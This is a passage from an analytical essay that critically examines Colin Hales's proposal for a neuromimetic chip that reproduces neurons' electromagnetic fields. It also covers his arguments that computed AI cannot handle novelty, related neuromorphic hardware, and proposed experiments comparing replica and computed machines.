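A newer device from the University of Southern California (USC) comes closer. USC Viterbi's *Artificial neurons developed by USC team replicate biological function* (2025) announced it on 28 October as a step towards smaller and more efficient chips. PsyPost's *Brain-mimicking artificial neuron could solve AI’s growing energy problem* explains that each neuron consists of a transistor, a resistor and a diffusive memristor. A memristor is a component whose conductivity depends on the current that has already passed through it. In this one, a voltage pushes silver ions through a thin oxide until they form a conducting bridge and the neuron produces a pulse. When the voltage drops, the silver drifts apart and breaks the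 bridge. The three parts are stacked, and according to SciTechDaily the active region of each neuron covers about 4 square micrometres.

Joshua Yang, who leads the work, concedes in ARY News' *USC researchers build artificial neurons using ion motion, mimicking brain* that the ions are different from the brain's, but says that "the physics governing the ion motion and the dynamics are very similar". This directly challenges Hales, since moving ions are very close to the brain's signalling physics. But the ions do a different job in the memristor, where silver forms the passage for the current and electrons carry most of it. In a neuron, a protein forms the passage and ions carry the current through it. The USC team wanted to save space and energy, and its design does not rely on neurons influencing each other through a shared field.

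Some hardware doesn't follow a model of a neuron. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rager and Webster describe tangles of silver nanowires that reorganise themselves as signals pass through them, which gives the material a short-term memory. Such a tangle isn't a copy of brain tissue, but it would also be odd to call it a general-purpose computer in Hales's sense, because it doesn't work by running a model.

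These devices fit poorly into a scheme with replicas on one side and computed models on the other. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* handles them better by treating analogue chips with memristors as candidates for duplicating neural structures, but only relative to simple models of neural computation. The USC neuron may copy the motion of ions well but the field around a cell badly. Hales is still right about the narrower claim he made with Ericson, that nobody has built an inorganic device with fields structured like those of a neuron. But he can no longer reasonably say that everyone else leaves out *all* the brain's physics.

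### The neuromimetic chip

Hales calls his alternative a neuromimetic chip. *The Model-less Neuromimetic Chip*, the 2020 preprint, describes it as a form of inorganic artificial brain tissue that contains no abstract model of the brain's physics or function. The chip would produce electric and magnetic fields of the same form as those in nerve tissue, and those fields would contribute to how it works. A large enough chip should therefore give off signals like those that doctors pick up from the scalp with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields. Researchers could use these signals to check whether the chip had the right fields, but not whether it could think.

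The basic unit is an artificial patch of membrane containing an artificial ion channel. Hales told LaForge that the patch's field would itself have the voltages that a neuromorphic chip models. If many patches were put together, their fields would overlap and each would alter the voltage across the others, so no table or program would have to calculate the effect. "If you place these fields inside each other they compute cognition", he wrote. He gave no evidence for this claim, which his chip is supposed to test.

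The chip would not need the brain's ions. Hales explained to Hunt that Maxwell's equations are the same whether an ion or an electron produces the field, so the chip can use the charges already found in semiconductors. The USC team kept the moving ions but not the shared field, whereas Hales would keep the field and replace the ions. So he accepts that at least one part of the brain's material is replaceable.

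Hales and Ericson would rely heavily on computers to design the chip, solving Maxwell's equations for a proposed layout to predict its fields. They would then send the layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other people's designs, and the finished chip would produce the fields itself. Using computers this way is consistent with Hales's objection to computing models of the brain, because the computer is only a design tool, as it is for an aircraft wing.

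"Model-less" is harder to accept. Somebody has to decide at what voltage the artificial channel opens, how quickly it closes and how many channels go on each patch. Those decisions come from measurements of real channels, summarised in the same sort of curves that the Stanford engineers used. The curves would be built into the finished chip's shape and materials, even though the chip would not calculate anything from them. If Hales copied the wrong features of the membrane, his chip would leave out something important, the same mistake he and Ericson warn modellers about.

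### Prototypes 20,000 times too big

According to the 2020 preprint, the first prototype results were expected "over the coming years". In June 2022, Hales told the AGI mailing list that he was building the chip at the University of Melbourne. By 18 August he was working on a single patch of membrane at more than 50,000 times natural size, with "one big ugly 'ion channel'" in the middle, and was calibrating the equipment for positioning a sensor around it. He promised the "endless argument" would be over before the end of the year.

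In May 2025, Hales showed Hunt an early test piece made of copper and plastic at 20,000 times natural size. It had taken two years to be able to make it. He had left off the ion channel so that he could measure how well the plate stored charge and how much leaked away. He called the piece "essentially a flat plate capacitor". When Hunt asked him to imagine commercial chips within five years, Hales said there would never be enough money.

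Nothing published since then appears to report measurements from either prototype. In August 2025 Hales was still writing on Bluesky about the "missing" artificial brain tissue, and the picture of a nerve cell's field he posted that October was calculated by a computer.

The enlargement makes the patch easier to build and measure, but it also changes the field. A membrane 5 nanometres thick becomes 100 micrometres thick at 20,000 times natural size. If the voltage across it stays at 70 millivolts, the field falls from 14 million volts per metre to

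0.07 volts ÷ 0.0001 metres = 700 volts per metre.

| | Membrane thickness | Field at 70 millivolts | Voltage needed for the natural field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living cell | 5 nanometres | 14,000,000 volts per metre | 0.07 volts |
| 20,000 times natural size | 100 micrometres | 700 volts per metre | 1,400 volts |
| 50,000 times natural size | 250 micrometres | 280 volts per metre | 3,500 volts |

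A good plastic sheet 100 micrometres thick can withstand 1,400 volts. But the ion channel is supposed to be an open hole through the sheet, and air in a gap that size sparks at around 900 volts, so the channel probably could not withstand 1,400.

Hales may not need to reproduce the field's natural strength at this stage. If every dimension grows by the same factor and the voltage stays the same, the field weakens everywhere by that factor but keeps its shape, so a large model is a sensible way to map the field around a channel. But Maxwell's equations, which nobody doubts, already predict that shape. A perfect measurement of one patch would show that Hales had built what he intended, but it could not settle the argument about intelligence. The first informative prototype would need at least two patches with working channels, close enough for the field of one to change what the other does.

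### Can a foundry make it?

Hales and Ericson say it is now "routine" for foundries to work at the scale of the brain's field sources, with features of about 5 nanometres. They confuse a product name with a measurement. In the chips that manufacturers call "5-nanometre", which went into mass production in 2020, neighbouring transistor gates are about 50 nanometres apart and the finest wires repeat roughly every 30 nanometres. Very few parts of such a transistor measure 5 nanometres in any direction.

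This matters less than it might seem, because the 5 nanometres is the membrane's thickness, and foundries regularly deposit insulating films thinner than that. The spacing between ion channels is much wider. In the part of a neuron where spikes begin, estimates of one or two hundred sodium channels per square micrometre imply a spacing of 70 to 100 nanometres, which a modern foundry can manage. But no foundry offers a standard component that opens and closes like an ion channel while producing a similar field around it.

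An ordinary transistor would be a poor substitute for an ion channel because it is much less sensitive to the small voltage changes through which Hales wants fields to influence the chip. At room temperature, a transistor's current grows at most about tenfold for each extra 60 millivolts on its gate. Hodgkin and Huxley found that the sodium conductance of a squid axon, at the low end of its curve, grows tenfold in about 9 millivolts, because several charges in each channel move together. The shift of about 0.3 millivolts that Lee and colleagues' applied fields caused would therefore increase the sodium conductance by about 8 percent but the transistor's current by only about 1 percent.

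### What the design leaves open

Raising the voltages would help but would also produce more heat. The energy needed to charge a capacitor rises with the square of the voltage, so spikes ten times larger, like those of the 1991 silicon neuron, take a hundred times as much energy on the same capacitor. Hales wants to stack his patches in three dimensions, and a solid block of silicon would need some way to carry heat out of its middle, as blood does in a brain.

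The chip also needs a conducting material between its cells. The salty water around real neurons concentrates an outside field across their membranes. In a solid insulator, the field would instead spread through the whole block, and much less of it would fall across each patch. The wiring that powers the chip must also not drown out the fields.

Hales would also need long-distance wiring, because a single neuron's field affects only its near neighbours, while axons can carry signals from one side of the brain to the other. He could build axons out of rows of patches, each setting off the next. But he would need a physical path for every connection, since a memory table like Stanford's would bring back the computer he wants to get rid of.

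Learning may be the largest gap in Hales's proposal. Brains learn mostly by strengthening and weakening synapses, but also by growing new connections and changing their ion channels. Hales says that his chip's physics will be adaptive and that the fields will adapt "naturally", but a copper plate with a hole in it does not change with experience. Some part of the chip has to change for it to learn. A memristor is an obvious candidate because its conductivity depends on its past, so Hales might have to borrow from neuromorphic engineers.

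Hales and Ericson argue that chemistry is electromagnetic too, which raises a difficult question for Hales's theory. A chip that copies only the fields around the membrane leaves out most of the brain's electromagnetism, including everything that dopamine and other chemical messengers do. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) emphasises the brain's many cell types and the complexity of their networks. Hales needs a reason to think that the membrane's field is the part that matters and that a chip can leave out this variety. Here too, some neuromorphic work is ahead of him. In 2020, Keene and colleagues connected an organic device to living cells that release dopamine, and the dopamine changed the strength of the artificial synapse.

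### McFadden's hybrid

McFadden (2025), in *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, also considers the brain's fields important, but proposes a machine that is partly an ordinary computer instead of a copy of the brain's membranes. One layer of digital logic would run conventional AI programs and give off fields. In a second layer, those fields would combine, reinforcing each other in some places and cancelling in others. A third would contain field-sensitive components, such as special transistors, that let the combined field alter what the digital logic does next. McFadden thinks the brain has a similar division, with unconscious processing in its network of neurons and conscious thought in its field, and predicts that such a machine would be conscious.

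His best evidence that electronics can use stray fields is a 1990s experiment at the University of Sussex. Researchers started with randomly configured chips and repeatedly kept the ones slightly better at telling two musical tones apart. After 5,000 generations they had a chip that did it well. Some of its components had no wires to the input or output, but the chip worked worse without them. The researchers thought these components were probably acting through electromagnetic coupling, which engineers normally try hard to prevent. The experiment shows that trial and error can find uses for effects nobody designed. But an ordinary circuit can also tell two tones apart, so the result isn't evidence that these effects produce anything like general intelligence.

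McFadden's hybrid has a practical advantage over the neuromimetic chip because its digital layer could learn by known methods. He calls the architecture "very sketchy" and admits that nobody has a learning method for the field layer, and that outside interference could disrupt it.

The parts Hales suggests for the field layer include waveguides, resonators and antennas, which work with waves about the size of the device or smaller. On a chip one centimetre across, those waves have frequencies of around 30 billion cycles per second, while the brain's rhythms mostly stay below a few hundred. Even at 1,000 cycles per second, an electromagnetic wave in brain tissue would be more than 100 metres long, so the brain's fields add together without forming separate crests and troughs inside the skull. In his preprint, Hales correctly calls such fields "quasistatic", meaning that they change too slowly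 to behave like radio waves.

Hales thinks a machine needs the brain's own arrangement of fields, which McFadden's hybrid would lack almost as completely as a laptop does. But if McFadden is right that what matters is bringing information together in a single field, Hales does not need to imitate a membrane.

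## Can computed AI handle the unknown, and how could Hales's claim be tested?

Hales predicts that a computed machine will fail when it encounters something nobody prepared it for. Scientists regularly encounter such things, so he has long used scientific discovery as his test case. In *An Empirical Framework for Objective Testing for P-Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Hales (2009) gave two reasons for thinking that a computer cannot make discoveries the way people do.

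Hales's first argument is that the senses are ambiguous. The eye reacts in the same way to a particle of light whether it has crossed a room or a galaxy. Hales argues that a computer receives only such signals, whereas a scientist also has conscious experience, which presents the outside world. But in his own diagrams the scientist and the computer receive identical signals, and the scientist's experience arises inside the skull, so it can't contain information about the outside world that the signals didn't carry. The brain adds expectations about what probably caused the signals, which come from evolution and past experience, but a computer can have expectations too. Hales writes that experience reaches the world "by means unspecified", so he doesn't explain how it could supply information that the signals lack, as his argument requires.

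The second reason is the no-free-lunch theorem, a result about machine learning. Suppose a lamp has a dial with four settings, and you have seen whether it lights up at three of them. If every possible pattern is equally likely, the fourth setting is as likely to be on as off, and no way of predicting it from the other three can beat a coin toss. More generally, no learning method beats chance on unseen cases when its results are averaged over all possible patterns, and this applies to brains as much as to computers. Both can learn because the real world is far more regular than a random pattern, so a method that relies on regularity does better than chance.

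### The computed scientist of 2011

Two years later, Hales made a stronger claim in *On the status of computationalism as a law of nature* (2011). He imagined a computed scientist in three scenarios and concluded that computationalism is false, "with certainty in one very specific, critical place".

In the first scenario, which concerns ignorance, Hales argues that you can simulate a scientist only if you already know everything, which would make the simulation pointless. In 2009 he had compared such a machine to an actor with a script. He confuses knowing how a scientist works with knowing what the scientist will find. A chess programmer has to give the program a way of choosing moves, but doesn't have to know which moves it will choose, and often loses to it.

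Hales relies most on the second scenario, in which the computed scientist can never propose or debate computationalism as a law of nature. In August 2009, he argued on the Everything List mailing list that if computationalism is true, a computed model and the natural thing should never differ, so a single difference would refute it. The difference, he said, is that a computed scientist could never discover that it lived in a world where computationalism is false. It could produce all the right sentences for the debate. But Hales considers the human brain an "informal system", meaning one that is both inconsistent and incomplete, and he thinks such systems could fake all the evidence the computed scientist ever sees.

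Hales's argument starts from a mistaken definition of computationalism. In the thread *Can mind be a computation if physics is fundamental?* (2009), he defined it as the equivalence of any natural thing with a sufficiently detailed computed model of it. On that definition a computed fire should burn, which hardly anyone believes. The logician Bruno Marchal replied that this was not computationalism, which is the claim that a person is a machine, not that the universe is one. Someone who thinks minds are computations but fires are not can accept any number of differences between models and nature.

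Quentin Anciaux (2009) found another gap, which is that Hales assumes his conclusion. Hales starts from the premise that humans are informal systems and computers are not, but if computationalism is true, a human mind is itself a program with data. Hales also granted, in the message Anciaux was answering, that a brilliant virtual reality could fool a human completely. If a perfect fake can fool both people and computers, being fooled by one doesn't distinguish them.

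Inconsistency does not put the brain beyond computation either. A program can follow its rules exactly and still output contradictory statements. Marchal accused Hales of confusing levels, and this is probably the clearest case, since the rules that run a system can be consistent even when its beliefs are not.

In the third scenario, the computed scientist studies humans and itself, looking for the law of nature that produced it. Hales thinks it would fail because of liars, another of his examples of informal systems. Human scientists have trouble with liars too, but they cope by checking what people say against what they do, and a computed scientist could do the same.

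But Hales also makes a large concession in this scenario. He says that if a computed scientist passed a practical test of scientific behaviour, the result would support computationalism. This is sensible, but it fits badly with the second scenario, because if he had already refuted computationalism with certainty, no test result could support it.

Hales has not proved that computers can't think, and others have also failed to prove it. William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, notes in *Will AI Succeed?* that no argument for the non-computability of cognition has won general acceptance, unlike the proof that no program can solve the halting problem (deciding, for every program, whether it will ever stop). In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) responds to a book by Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that nobody can perfectly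 model the human brain. He replies that they show, at most, that such a model is impossible in practice with present mathematics.

### From "false" to "untested"

By 2019 Hales was asking for much less. On the AGI mailing list, he denied having called replication the only way and asked researchers to try both replication and computation and compare the results. He did not insist on electromagnetic fields either. Anyone who thought a quantum effect inside nerve cells was essential could put that effect on a chip to test the idea.

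In December 2020 Hales pointed his critics to a passage in his chip preprint where he does not contest that computers might match the brain "under circumstances not yet understood". He complained that AI researchers assume computers can match it and never run a test that allows for the possibility that they can't.

The modest claim is much easier to defend than the 2011 one, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to pay for the chip, because "nobody has tried this" is also true of many machines that would not work. To expect the chip to do better than a computer, one needs a reason to think computers will get stuck. When Hales gives that reason, he tends to return to the strong claim, as he did on the podcast in 2025.

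### Is the intelligence in AI "numerically zero"?

Hales told Hunt that the amount of intelligence in AI is "actually numerically zero". He defines intelligence as the ability to acquire a new capability autonomously, so the difficult things AI can already do don't count. He said that every kind of AI since the invention of computers has had the same failing, an "inability to handle novelty".

Other academics reach nearly the opposite conclusion about similar systems. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who argue that some artificial systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They concede that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. Hales would presumably reply that they are measuring capability, which leaves the question of how AI does on his own definition.

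Mathematical discovery by computers is the hardest evidence for Hales to explain away. In 2023 Google DeepMind used a system called FunSearch to look for large cap sets, which are collections of points on a certain kind of many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. A language model writes short programs, and the system builds on the ones that score best. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a larger cap set than mathematicians had known. No one could have scripted this, because no one knew the answer. The result refutes the first scenario of 2011 as a general claim about computers and discovery.

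Hales could still reply that his argument was about learning the laws of an unfamiliar physical world, whereas mathematics can be done without observing anything. He could add that producing a mathematical result doesn't mean a system has gained a lasting ability. FunSearch saved its best programs, but the search did not change the language model that wrote them.

His definition is most directly relevant to whether a model can keep learning after training. Most language models' weights, the strengths of their internal connections, stay fixed from then on. The models can still learn an unfamiliar notation or rule from examples in their input and use it immediately. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* explains that such models keep no working memory inside the network and instead reread an ever longer input. They lose what they learned this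 way when the input is gone, unless someone saves it or the model writes itself notes.

Engineers can also let the weights keep changing. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof tackled hard Olympiad problems by generating and practising on variants of them, adjusting its own network until it found a proof. It acquired an ability it lacked when it was given the problem, though in a narrow field where it can check its own answers. The main obstacle to doing this more widely is that new training tends to overwrite old skills. Brains are much better at learning over many years without losing what they already know.

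So "numerically zero" is wrong, even by Hales's own definition. He could fairly say that computed AI is still poor at lasting, self-directed learning in the physical world. But nothing about this weakness suggests that missing electromagnetic fields are the cause, and engineers have made progress on it by changing programs.

### Two rooms and a knight's move

The 2009 paper describes a test of scientific behaviour that would be a better guide than his remarks on the podcast. A robot enters an unfamiliar room containing a hidden supply of energy that it can't work out how to reach. It then moves to a second room, where objects repeatedly arrange themselves in the pattern of a knight's move in chess (one step, a right-angle turn, two steps). Each time they complete the pattern, the robot receives a little energy. It then returns to the first room, where it can release the hidden supply only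 by making the same pattern out of completely different objects.

The robot's designers would know its permitted size and abilities but nothing about the rooms. Human volunteers would take the same test inside equipment that limited them to the robot's senses and movements, and their results would set the time limits. Repeated trials with different laws would show whether new learning damaged old learning, a known weakness of computed AI.

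This is a good test that a computed machine could take now, but nobody seems to have run it. Current AI seems able to see the pattern and repeat it with other objects, although it might have trouble with the perception and physical handling.

Hales designed the test to detect consciousness, on the grounds that nothing could do science without it. If a computer passed, he would have to accept either that computers can be conscious or that the test doesn't detect consciousness. In both cases, the computer would have shown the behaviour he says it lacks, and he conceded in 2011 that this would support computationalism.

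### Comparing two artificial brains

Hales's later proposal, from the 2019 discussions, was a double-blind experiment comparing an artificial brain that runs a model with a replica that uses the brain's physics. Researchers would start with a single artificial cell and build up, giving both machines the same things to learn and checking each against living tissue. They would look for the point at which the model stopped performing as well as the replica. Hales told Hunt that he would gladly supply chips to anyone who wanted to compare his robots with computer-controlled ones.

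Take a task that neither machine has met before:

| Replica | Computed model | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Learns it | Learns it equally well | Against Hales, since the task does not need brain-like fields |
| Learns it | Fails | For Hales, if nothing else explains the difference |
| Fails | Learns it | Against Hales, and more strongly if it happens with well-built replicas |
| Fails | Fails | Very little, since both machines may be badly built |

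One of Hales's correspondents asked in 2020 what anyone would learn if the chip showed no intelligence. A first failure would teach us almost nothing, because early versions of most machines fail. Hales would therefore need to say in advance how good a replica has to be before its failure counts against his claim, since otherwise he could blame any failure on the prototype.

If an experiment finds no difference between the machines, it may have been too small to detect one. The researchers should decide beforehand how small a gap in learning counts as negligible, and run enough trials to show that the real gap is smaller than that. They would also have to hide any difference in speed, because judges could use a slow reply to identify the machine running a model.

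If only the replica learned, Hales would have an important result, but he would not have shown that fields were responsible. His chip would differ from the computer in many other ways. All its parts would act at once and in continuous time, its components would be noisy, and it might have more adjustable connections. The computed model might also contain a mistake or leave out a known effect. If so, researchers should correct the model and repeat the comparison. The result would count against computation in general only if the gap remained after every reasonable correction.

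The 2009 paper suggests one of the necessary controls, a way to switch the suspected physics off and on. On a chip, thin earthed sheets of metal between the patches could block their fields. Even this would not be enough, because a chip designed to send signals through fields will obviously suffer when it loses them, just as a computer suffers when someone cuts its wires. A third version of the chip should therefore block the fields and use wires to deliver the same influences from patch to patch. The comparison then gives two separate quantities:

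effect of the coupling = score with fields − score with fields blocked

effect of its being electromagnetic = score with fields − score with equivalent wires

A large first quantity would show that the sideways influences matter, but Hales also needs the second to be large. If the second were close to zero, wires could do what the fields do, and a program probably could too. The wires would also have to carry the influences accurately enough, because a poor copy could make the second quantity look large.

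The replica is a long way off, since Hales has shown only an enlarged patch of membrane. But researchers can run half of the experiment without it, because computed machines can already attempt the learning tasks. Any task these machines master doesn't require a special chip.

### Would the machine feel anything?

Hales is more cautious about whether his robots would be conscious than his theory might suggest. He told Hunt that he and his colleague Peter Kitchener never talk about consciousness when they describe their robots, because neither they nor anyone else can make solid claims about it. When Hunt pointed out that much of Hales's writing is about consciousness, Hales agreed and explained that the subject still puts off funders.

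Hales has been less cautious about computers. In a 2005 discussion, *Kaboom*, he suggested that being a silicon computer might be like being a hot rock. His own chip would probably be made of silicon too, so his doubt is about how a computer's fields are arranged rather than its material.

Contrary to Koch and Tononi, Hales expects a machine without a first-person perspective to show a lasting deficit, because he thinks animals evolved experience to deal with new things and survive. In 2009 he supported this by pointing out that scientists who hallucinate or close their eyes do worse science. But closing your eyes removes information as well as experience, so this example doesn't show which of the two the scientist needed.

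Blindsight, which he also mentions, is a better case. People with this condition can respond to objects in a part of their visual field where they report seeing nothing. They do so less well than people with ordinary sight, and often only when someone asks them to guess. This may mean that experience helps us use what we perceive. But the brain damage that removed the experience also removed much of the visual processing, which could explain the deficit by itself.

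The Transmitter's article separates intelligence from consciousness, which Hales refuses to do. It argues that AI can become intelligent without resembling a brain, but expresses doubt that an ordinary digital computer could be conscious. Such a computer works in discrete steps, and someone could slow it to one step per year. Would it then spend a year frozen in a single feeling? The example makes computer consciousness seem odd, but the slowed machine would eventually give the same answers, so any lack of experience would not affect what it works out.

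When Hunt raised the ethics of making something that can feel pain, Hales said he had often thought about the question during his 22 years of work. He said "we have to build it to prove it", which means taking the ethical risk before knowing whether the chip can feel pain. He compared this to the atomic bomb, though he thinks his own case is at least controllable. Even building the chip might not settle whether it has experiences, because the robot's behaviour would be evidence of experience only for people who already accept the link Hales draws between behaviour and experience.

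He took a more relaxed view in his 2009 paper. Once a machine passed his test, scientists would have to consider whether it deserved the treatment they give laboratory animals, but until then he thought such discussions "moot". This conflicts with his statement in the next paragraph that failing the test is not evidence of a lack of consciousness. The conflict matters because he planned to motivate the robot by making it feel something like hunger as its battery ran down, which he called a "do science or die" situation. If the hunger were real, machines that failed the test would starve.
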